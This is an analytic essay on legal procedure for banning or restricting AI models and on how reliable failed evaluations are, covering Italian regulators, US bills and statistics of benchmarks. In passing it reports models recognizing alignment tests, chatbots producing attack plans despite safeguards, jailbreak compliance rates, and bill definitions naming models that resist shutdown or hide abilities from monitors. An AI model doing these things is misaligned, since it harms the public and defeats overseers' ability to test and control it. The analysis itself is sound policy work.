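The Garante's claim of urgency was only partly convincing. The breach was new, but ChatGPT had been available for four months, and the other complaints already applied in December. A ten-day warning might have produced the same changes without the shutdown. Still, the Garante heard the company quickly and told it exactly how to return to the market, and the exclusion lasted about four weeks.

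In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine in the same case. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it, and a Rome court annulled it in March 2026, almost three years after the emergency order. The ruling didn't address that order or compensate OpenAI for the weeks it had lost in 2023.

The Garante treated DeepSeek differently, at about the time US states began banning it. On January 28, 2025, it asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them, and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied almost at once that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, and on January 30 the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

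DeepSeek therefore had a chance to respond, but used it to deny that the Garante had any authority over it. It offered nothing that the Garante could turn into a list of conditions like the one it had set for OpenAI. No court appears to have ruled on the order. DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which investigated whether the company warned users clearly enough about false answers and closed the case after it promised better warnings.

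The Garante could not easily repeat its ChatGPT order today. OpenAI has since made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's regulator takes the lead, and regulators in other countries can impose their own urgent measures for no more than three months. Each national authority can still act alone against a company with no establishment in the EU, such as DeepSeek in January 2025.

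## US proposals to block model releases, and the use of classified evidence

US law has no general equivalent of the European Commission's power to take an AI model off the market. The federal government runs a voluntary testing program. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would allow models to be blocked or shut down, but none had become law by early December 2026. Some of the evidence for an order to block or shut down a model would probably be classified, so a developer might have to contest the order without seeing all the evidence.

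### Classified tests under the June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

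The order says it does not authorize a licensing requirement, so a developer can still release a covered model. It tells the agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public won't get the usual chance to comment on the criteria.

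This secrecy matters little while the program is voluntary. However, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, warns that developers that don't take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. A developer that lost contracts this way would have trouble proving it, just as contractors do when they allege de facto debarment.

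Officials also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. If that lasts, developers will lose a useful way to find flaws like the uneven use of filters in the GLM-5.2 comparison.

The Commerce Department may already have a stronger tool in export controls. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Such letters can impose a license requirement on one company without advance notice. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most ordinary court review, so a company's main recourse is to appeal within the department, apart from constitutional claims.

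### Two House bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it on July 23 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced the same day, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

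| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" has occurred outside testing |
| Proof | "Adequate evidence" | Not specified |
| Advance notice | Required, with a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent | Not required |
| Length of order | Provisional: up to 45 days. Final: 90 days, renewable | No limit |
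| Review by the department | Hearing on request, with a decision within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision within 5 days |
| Court review | District court in Washington, D.C., once the order is final | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order |
| Effect during review | Stays in force unless the court suspends it | Stays in force during the department's review |

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

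The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model could fall outside the bill if its developer trained it efficiently enough.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading human control. The bill defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition concerns the timing of the risk rather than the harm, so a model already on sale that could help someone build a weapon in five years might qualify. Courts might read the word more strictly, but Congress would do better to say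 that the harm must be near.

The warning could come from a private tester, because the largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess them continually. If this verifier decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. A verifier would generally lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix. This would give verifiers a reason to raise false alarms, though wanting to keep a client may discourage them.

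The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip these steps if the risk was too imminent. Since every order under this power involves an imminent risk, the exception could easily become the usual practice. The Secretary would still have to explain in writing why there was no time for the usual steps, and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem afterward.

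Before making the finding needed for a final order, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant published methods. But the bill doesn't require Commerce to publish any, and a classified benchmark wouldn't count as published. Commerce would therefore have fewer requirements to meet if it kept all its tests secret.

The deadlines favor the developer. If it asks for a hearing on the first day, it should have a decision by about day 31. If the Secretary never decides, the provisional order lapses after 45 days and can't become final. The Secretary also can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

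At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this the burden of "justifying the order", which makes the standard sound higher than it is. Agencies must meet the same low standard to suspend a contractor. That standard seems right for the first 45 days but too low for a final order, because the Secretary could renew one every 90 days without limit. The bill provides no new hearing at renewal, although the developer could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

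Courts could review a provisional order only after a final order was issued. If no final order followed, a developer might lose 45 days of sales without any judge deciding whether the provisional order was lawful. The bill preserves claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but it isn't clear that this covers a claim that the Secretary used the power unfairly in a particular case.

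Courts would review final orders under the arbitrary and capricious standard, and could suspend an order only if they determined that it was unlawful. Courts normally grant temporary relief to a party that is likely to win and would otherwise suffer serious harm, but under this bill the developer would apparently have to prove the order unlawful before getting that relief.

Unless it said otherwise, an order would also cover later versions made by modifying the model, so a developer couldn't escape it by retraining. But each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would work, and the Secretary would have to lift it once those conditions were met. The Pentagon did not tell Anthropic what conditions or fixes would end its exclusion, or commit to ending it if they were met.

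The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export control letter based on that risk would have to follow the same procedure. Officials could still try to avoid the hearing by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

### Shutdown after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would require an incident outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a failed evaluation would not qualify. The listed incidents include a model resisting shutdown, concealing its abilities from a monitoring system, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct.

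A developer can usually contest an incident more easily than a risk, because it can produce logs and dispute what the model did. But the bill also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. One example is disobeying an instruction in a "high-stakes context", which could describe many ordinary errors. Models that escape from a test would also raise the same question they have raised in Europe, because the resulting harm happens outside the test even though the testing caused it.

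The Secretary's action must be proportionate, and could be as mild as suspending particular accounts. The bill otherwise gives the developer very little procedural protection. It doesn't entitle the developer to see the evidence, and a petition fails if the department doesn't answer it within five days. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, delay disadvantages the government. The developer would get a hearing before the department could fine it for disobeying a shutdown order, but not before the shutdown itself. EU law has a similar imbalance between fines and recalls.

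A quick shutdown is easy to defend if a model is attacking hospitals, but an order with no end date is harder to defend. The department could investigate once the model was off and then decide whether to renew the order.

### The Senate talks

Senate negotiators were drafting a broader power in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report, says the draft would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

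The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government should have to block releases. A right to go to court could mean a new hearing on the facts, as in a contract dispute, or a deferential review of the agency's record. It also matters whether the developer could release the model while the case was pending.

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Senator Ted Cruz said that any committee vote on the bill would have to wait for the session after the November election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senator John Kennedy had meanwhile planned his own kill switch bill (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), but senators didn't expect it to advance either. Like the No Adversarial AI Act, all these bills will lapse in January 2027 unless they pass first.

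### Does a developer have a right to an unreleased model?

Mark and Scher call the due process concerns about a licensing scheme "negligible". They argue that a developer waiting for approval, like the teacher in *Roth*, wants something it isn't yet entitled to.

The opposing view is that an unreleased model can still be valuable property. The developer has paid to train it and owns the weights, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. The developer may also be using the model internally, and an order under the FRONTIER Act could forbid that use.

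The opposing view seems stronger for the two House bills. Neither requires a license before release, so an emergency order would take away a freedom the developer already had. Mark and Scher's view fits a true licensing law better, because the developer would know from the start that it needed permission.

A developer could also argue that blocking a release restricts speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a case about encryption software in which judges distinguished code that people can read from code that only instructs a machine. They note that the case isn't binding precedent. Even if the First Amendment applies, they expect courts to uphold a licensing scheme with enough procedural safeguards.

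Treating a model release as speech could give a developer more procedural protection than due process would. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof and allowed only a brief restraint before a prompt court decision. The FRONTIER Act's ban on early court review would be hard to reconcile with those requirements if they applied to model releases. The government would answer that it was restricting the model's capabilities, not speech.

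### *Ralls* and the right to unclassified evidence

The best precedent on secret evidence is the case of Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. In 2012 Ralls bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near restricted airspace that the Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, intervened after the purchase. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Nobody had shown the company the evidence or told it what the danger was.

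In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls was entitled to notice of the proposed action, access to the unclassified evidence for it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The government argued that Ralls had no protected interest because it had bought the wind farm projects knowing the president might undo the deal. The court disagreed because Ralls already owned the projects under state law. The ruling helps an AI developer that has finished a model knowing the government might restrict it.

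The court did not require the government to disclose classified evidence. In an AI case, the unclassified evidence might include the model version, the filters and the number of attempts, which would be enough to find a wrong setting. Or it might be only a few news articles, with everything important classified. In a 2010 case about an Iranian opposition group, the D.C. Circuit noted that it had never decided whether an agency could rely critically on classified material that the other side hadn't seen.

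The FRONTIER Act would go further than *Ralls* by entitling the developer to "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified material. This may be an oversight, because the bill does allow redactions in published orders and classified annexes in reports to Congress. The government would probably refuse to hand over classified prompts, and the bill has no provision for such a refusal.

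### How thin the record can be

Seeing the evidence helps a company more if a court will reject a weak case. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The main evidence was Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI, and an award its founder had received for service to the Chinese state. In March a federal judge blocked the listing. He read the law as requiring effective control by the Chinese military or government, or something close to it, and found that the evidence didn't show that level of control. The Pentagon dropped the listing in May.

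Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, challenged a similar listing and lost in the district court in 2025. By then Congress had passed a broader law covering civilian companies that contribute to China's defense industry. Links such as research ties to a Chinese ministry or a location in certain industrial zones counted as contributing. The judge found enough evidence that Hesai met that definition. Hesai's 2026 appeal succeeded only on procedure, so the listing stayed in force.

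Xiaomi and Hesai got different results largely because different laws applied to them. Xiaomi could win by showing that the Pentagon had not proved control, while Hesai had to deny looser kinds of connection. A law that required only a "present" risk would put an AI developer in Hesai's position, because almost any worrying test result would be some evidence of such a risk.

### Answering evidence that stays secret

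The simplest remedy is an unclassified summary. In *Fares v. Smith* (2018), which concerned sanctions on alleged drug money launderers, the D.C. Circuit accepted summaries in place of evidence the government couldn't disclose. For an AI test, a summary containing only "the model poses a serious cyber risk" would be useless. A good summary would give the version, settings and number of attempts, as CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment did, and would also define success. Testers could usually disclose all this without revealing an attack. Some agencies also want secrecy to keep developers from training on the test, but that concern is separate from national security and doesn't require classification.

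If the dispute is about the prompts themselves, the government could show them to a lawyer with a security clearance. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury Department should have tried providing a summary or using a cleared lawyer before freezing an Oregon charity's assets on secret evidence, although it found the error harmless. But a lawyer may not notice a wrong scoring rule, and usually couldn't discuss the prompts with the developer's uncleared engineers. Cleared engineers would be more useful, and Levi and colleagues advise developers to get clearances for the NSA's testing. A foreign developer such as DeepSeek is unlikely to get them. Even an American company depends on the government for its clearances, and courts rarely review a refusal.

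Finally, a judge can read the classified evidence without showing it to the other side. The D.C. Circuit allowed this in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), after the government revoked two foreign pilots' certificates on security grounds. The 2018 supply chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic also provides for it. This approach protects secrets best, but the judge hears from only one side. If Emil Michael's memorandum about Claude had been secret, Anthropic couldn't have corrected his technical mistake, and Judge Lin might have believed him.

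A judge in an AI case could reduce this problem by appointing a cleared expert to check the test. The developer could also propose settings for the government to use in a rerun on its own secure computers, with only the scores released. If the model still failed with its usual filters on, the developer would learn that those filters were not enough to pass the test, even without seeing a prompt. If it passed, the government would have to explain why the first result should count.

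## What a failed evaluation proves

A developer that sees a test result, even if only through a cleared expert, still has to show what is wrong with it. A model fails a test of behavior, such as refusing malicious requests, by doing badly, but it fails a test of dangerous capability, such as breaking into a network, by doing well. The same defect can therefore hurt a developer in one test and help it in another. For example, a scoring program that rejects correct answers makes a coding assistant look worse than it is, but it would make a hacking model look safer than it is.

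### When the test measures something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into the property of interest, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, for example, the property is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

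A jailbreak test has the same three parts. The property might be "how much the model would help a criminal", the task 30 malicious requests, and the metric the share of requests the model doesn't refuse. A developer could object that real criminals ask for other things, or that many of the answers were useless even though they weren't refusals. Either objection could be right even if the testers ran the test correctly.

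Such objections will often have some merit. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53 percent of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most articles defined the property being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose points for its formatting.

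These figures are rough, since two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The review also covers academic benchmarks published up to 2024, not government tests. And a benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued for its validity. An excluded developer therefore can't win just by citing the review, and has to show where the agency's own test falls short.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses AI systems that judge people. It gives the example of an employer who uses software to predict how long applicants will stay in a job, and rejects those with low scores because he takes a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The prediction may be accurate, but it is weak evidence of poor diligence, since people also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers.

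An agency that excludes a model can infer too much from a failed evaluation. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used. That is good evidence about how the model responds to the jailbreak. It is weaker evidence that criminals would get much practical help from the model, and still weaker evidence that the agency's own staff shouldn't use it to draft letters.

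Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to write a "Validity Case", which states the exact claim behind a decision, the evidence for it and the uses it supports. It also specifies what happens if the evidence fails, such as a narrower permitted use or a review of past decisions. A developer that raises a construct validity objection should probably aim for a narrower finding, because it can often show that the test supports a smaller exclusion than the agency chose, even though it can rarely prove that its model is safe.

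### Flawed questions and scoring

Sometimes a test is meant to measure the right property but includes bad questions. The best documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The model gets a description of a bug and has to change the code to fix it. Automatic checks that the model never sees then determine whether the change works.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 by having software engineers filter a larger benchmark, with three experts reviewing each problem. Coding ability mattered for safety as well as sales. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes it as a key component of OpenAI's "Medium" risk level for models that can act autonomously.

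In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is bad checks. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59 percent:

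- In 35.5 percent, the checks were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One required a function with a specific name that the problem never mentioned.
- In 18.8 percent, the checks were too wide and tested for things the problem didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but the checks covered three.
- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

The 59 percent figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI had picked because o3 struggled with them. The flawed problems, about 82 in all, make up 16 percent of the full set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so much of the models' apparent remaining weakness was due to flaws in the benchmark.

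The second reason is contamination: models had seen the questions or answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems.

Faulty checks lower a score and contamination raises it, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low. The set of problems can also vary. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed".

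Three experts had approved each problem in 2024, so expert review doesn't guarantee that a test's questions are sound. Finding the flaws took a lot of skilled work, which a developer might struggle to finish in the 30 days a contractor gets to answer a proposed debarment.

In its audit, OpenAI checked only problems its model had trouble with. An excluded developer would do the same and find mainly the errors that lowered its score. To get a fair picture, the agency should also check a sample of the answers it scored in the developer's favor.

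### Unequal conditions

An agency may exclude a model because it did worse than competing models, but the reliability of that comparison depends on the conditions under which each model was tested.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues argued that the arena favored a few large companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could withhold the scores of versions that did badly. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data, while 83 models with public weights had together received about 30 percent.

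The arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that any developer could submit models for testing before release. In their view, one company's decision to submit more versions didn't make the process unfair to the others.

The critics have the better argument about the published score. If a company tests 27 equally good versions, luck alone will on average put the highest score about two standard deviations above their true level, where a standard deviation is the typical size of the random error. The operators are right that the versions may really differ, in which case the best-scoring one may deserve its place. Collecting new votes on the version the company releases would remove most of the luck.

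How much unequal testing matters to an exclusion depends on whether the decision relies on comparing models. If the rule is "no worse than the leading US models", a developer can fairly object that the testers ran its rivals with extra filters, as CAISI did in its GLM-5.2 comparison. Under a fixed pass mark, better treatment of a rival doesn't make the developer's own score wrong, though it may mean the rival should have failed too.

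### Errors in the setup

A model may also fail because testers made mistakes in setting up the test environment. El Filali and Bedar point out that the task may be unclear, or that the "harness", the software that runs the test, may be broken.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no deliberately built way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

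According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They still had no login credentials, but the institute says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", like an attacker who already has a foothold.

Because of the error, the test is poor evidence that the models could get in from outside, but it is still strong evidence of what they could do once inside. The next version will test the two starting points separately, which is the right remedy.

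The institute disclosed this mistake itself. A developer would have struggled to find it from its model's answers alone, because that required knowing how the testers had meant to configure the network. This is a reason to give developers the test plan as well as the test record.

Other limits of the test were deliberate. Nobody was defending the network, which had no cloud systems or real users. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI later launched the model with tighter safeguards. An agency that wanted to exclude the public product would need to test it with those safeguards on. Testing without them makes sense if the agency is worried that someone might steal the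 model or learn to get around them.

The five hours in Constantin's headline is the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both figures are accurate, but an agency that quoted only the fastest run in a notice of exclusion would make the model look about three times as fast as it was in the median run.

### Different answers to the same question

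Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a question once and fail it the next time. A developer might rerun the prompt that produced a dangerous answer, get a harmless one, and tell the agency that it can't reproduce the problem. The harmless answer suggests only that the model doesn't fail every time, so it doesn't refute the original result.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's score depends on how success is counted. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four closely related prompts. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100 percent. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, they averaged 85.8 percent. For the least consistent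 of the 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores was 80 percentage points.

This test shows how much a score can depend on the rule for combining tries, though it isn't a safety test and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved pictures. An agency that chose that rule after seeing the results could decide whether many models passed or failed.

The right rule for judging failures depends on the danger. If a model refuses 97 percent of malicious requests, and each try is independent of the others, someone who can ask 20 times has a 46 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.97²⁰). For misuse, the agency should therefore consider the chance of any failure over many tries. The average failure rate may be good enough for an assistant that summarizes documents, where staff will notice and correct an occasional bad summary.

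A developer that can show its model fails only occasionally therefore has a stronger defense in the second case than in the first. El Filali and Bedar similarly argue that an agent that fails now and then may be unacceptable even if its average score is high.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agency allows a model to comply with at most 5 percent of malicious requests. The agency tests the model with 100 such requests, and it complies with 6. The observed rate is over the limit, but the true rate might not be.

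Statisticians express this doubt with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. For 6 failures in 100 trials, the interval is roughly 2 to 13 percent. A model with a true failure rate of 4 percent, which is within the limit, would fail six or more trials in about one out of five such tests.

If the agency runs 1,000 trials and the model fails 60, the interval is about 4.6 to 7.7 percent. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so ten times as many trials make it only about three times narrower. The longer test nearly rules out a true rate of 4 percent, but the interval still includes the 5 percent limit. If the model kept failing 6 percent of the time, the agency would need about 2,000 trials to get the whole interval above that limit.

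Whether the agency should need that much certainty is a question about the standard of proof, but the agency should at least know how uncertain its figure is. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Many hacking tests are far smaller, because each run takes hours. GPT-5.5 completed one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, "The Last Ones", in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With ten attempts, one more success raises the score by ten percentage points. Help Net Security reports that another model succeeded in 6 of 10, twice its figure for GPT-5.5. Two equally able models would differ by three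 or more successes about a quarter of the time.

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3 on a simulated network) | Under 1% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 (GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones) | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (another model on The Last Ones) | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | 74% to 100% |
| 6 of 100 (invented example) | 2% to 13% |
| 60 of 1,000 (invented example) | 4.6% to 7.7% |

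A small test can be enough when the result is extreme. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs show that it usually beats Zero Energy under those conditions, since luck can't plausibly explain that result.

These intervals account only for chance, not for a bad question or a wrong setting. A thousand trials with the wrong setting would give a narrow interval around the wrong value. The intervals also assume that the trials are independent. If the 100 malicious requests are really 10 requests, each worded in 10 slightly different ways, the wordings of each request will tend to get similar results, and the true interval will be wider.

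Testers can use the results so far to decide how many trials to run. The AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it once they are precise or stable enough. The agency should fix the stopping rule in advance. Otherwise, it could stop as soon as the model had an unlucky streak, or the developer could suspect it of doing so.

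### What GAO's tests of four chatbots showed

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office secretly tested the four most widely used AI chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, each produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours, two for bombings and two for attacks on the electrical grid. Safeguards reacted every time, for example by refusing or by suspending an account, but they didn't stop the chatbots from producing the plans. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible.

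The test was tiny, but it was enough to support its main conclusion, because one verified example shows that something is possible. If a developer had promised the government that its chatbot would never produce such a plan, it couldn't answer GAO by objecting to the sample size. It could only argue that the plan wouldn't work or that it had since fixed the version GAO tested.

The test can't show which chatbot is the most dangerous. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO randomly assigned each chatbot a single scenario and a letter from A to D, and that the summary doesn't reveal which chatbot each letter stands for. Naming them wouldn't help much. If one chatbot had produced a bombing plan in two hours and another had taken ten to plan an attack on the grid, the difference might come from the scenario or the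 user. GAO says that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

To rank the chatbots, GAO would have had to give each of them both scenarios many times, with equally skilled testers and the same time limits. It would also have needed a finer measure than whether a chatbot produced a plan, since all four did.

The results don't show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The chatbots revealed no new information, but GAO is concerned that they assembled existing information into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. A developer could reasonably ask how much danger its product adds, though saving an attacker weeks of planning is hardly trivial.

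An agency that excluded only one of the four because of this test would have to explain why it kept the other three. The findings better support a requirement for all four, such as fixing the weakness and taking a new test.

### From a failed test to an unsafe model

Even a well-run test will fail some safe models and pass some unsafe ones. How much a failure proves depends on how often the test makes each kind of error and on how common unsafe models are among the models tested.

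Suppose that 10 percent of the models an agency tests are unsafe. Its test catches 80 percent of the unsafe models, but it also wrongly fails 20 percent of the safe ones. If the agency tests 1,000 models, it should expect these results:

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe models | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 models that fail are unsafe, so a model that fails has about a 31 percent chance of being unsafe, even though the test catches 80 percent of unsafe models. Most of the failures are safe models because far more safe models than unsafe ones are tested.

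The failure should still raise the agency's estimate of the chance that this model is unsafe, from 10 percent before the test to 30 percent. This may be a good reason to investigate further or to limit how staff use the model, but it is a weak basis for telling the public that the model is dangerous.

The developer and the agency will disagree about the starting figure. If the agency tests only models that have already caused complaints, perhaps half of them are unsafe, and a model that fails then has an 80 percent chance of being unsafe. The developer will argue that its own model comes from a safer group, for example because earlier versions passed. Neither side can prove its figure, so each should explain how it arrived at it.

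A better test also helps. If the test wrongly failed only 5 percent of safe models, a failed model from the original group would have a 64 percent chance of being unsafe. The chance would also be 64 percent if a model failed two separate tests, each as good as the original test, and the tests' errors were independent. If both tests used the same faulty scoring rule, the second failure would add almost no evidence. Mukundan and colleagues warn about this problem in judging people, where several measures can agree because they share a bias.

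These numbers are invented, and for most AI evaluations nobody knows the real error rates. To measure them, testers would need models already known to be safe or unsafe. They could partly do this by deliberately weakening some models and seeing how often the test caught them. Dividing models into safe and unsafe is also a simplification, because safety is a matter of degree and depends on how a model is used. But an agency that can't estimate how often safe models fail its test shouldn't treat a failure as conclusive.

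### Unsafe models that pass

In the same example, 20 of the 740 models that pass are unsafe, or under 3 percent. The share could easily be higher in a real test, because models often recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledges this as a limitation of its own alignment tests. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

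A model may also pass a test of dangerous capability because the testers didn't give it enough time or computing power, so a pass doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but Thesis9 reports that it might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or different prompts. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated networks, the model's results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the institute expected it to do better with a higher limit.

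Small samples can hide a weakness as well as exaggerate one. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked. These weren't a random sample of all attacks, because developers can train their models against attacks that are already public. Even if they had been, a model vulnerable to 9 percent of all attacks would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of withstanding all 31.

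A developer has no reason to report errors that helped it, so a procedure that corrects mistakes only when the developer complains will gradually make the test more lenient. If the agency agrees to drop a bad question that the model failed, it should also look for bad questions that the model passed.

### What a test report should contain

El Filali and Bedar argue that when an evaluation decides whether an organization can use a model, outsiders must be able to audit it, including its questions, pass mark and scoring logic. Otherwise, they think, accountability turns into informal judgment and after-the-fact justification.

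| What the report should give | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and the date of the test | Whether the agency is excluding the version it tested, or a later one |
| The settings: filters, tools, instructions, time and token limits, starting access | Whether the model ran as customers use it, and whether its rivals ran the same way |
| Full transcripts, including the attempts the model passed | Whether the questions made sense, and whether the software broke down midway |
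| The scoring rules, the pass mark and the rule for combining repeated tries, with proof of when the agency chose them | Whether the scorer followed the rules, and whether the agency changed them after seeing the results |
| The number of trials, including any abandoned ones, and the uncertainty | Whether the result could easily be luck |
| A repeat by a second team | Whether the result depends on one team's mistakes |

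Reports should describe abandoned runs because testers could otherwise drop the inconvenient ones. The AI Security Institute started 12 runs with GPT-6 Astra and counted 11, all of them successes. According to Thesis9, an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the other run short, which is a good reason to leave it out. A reader who knew only about the 11 successes couldn't have judged whether leaving it out was justified.

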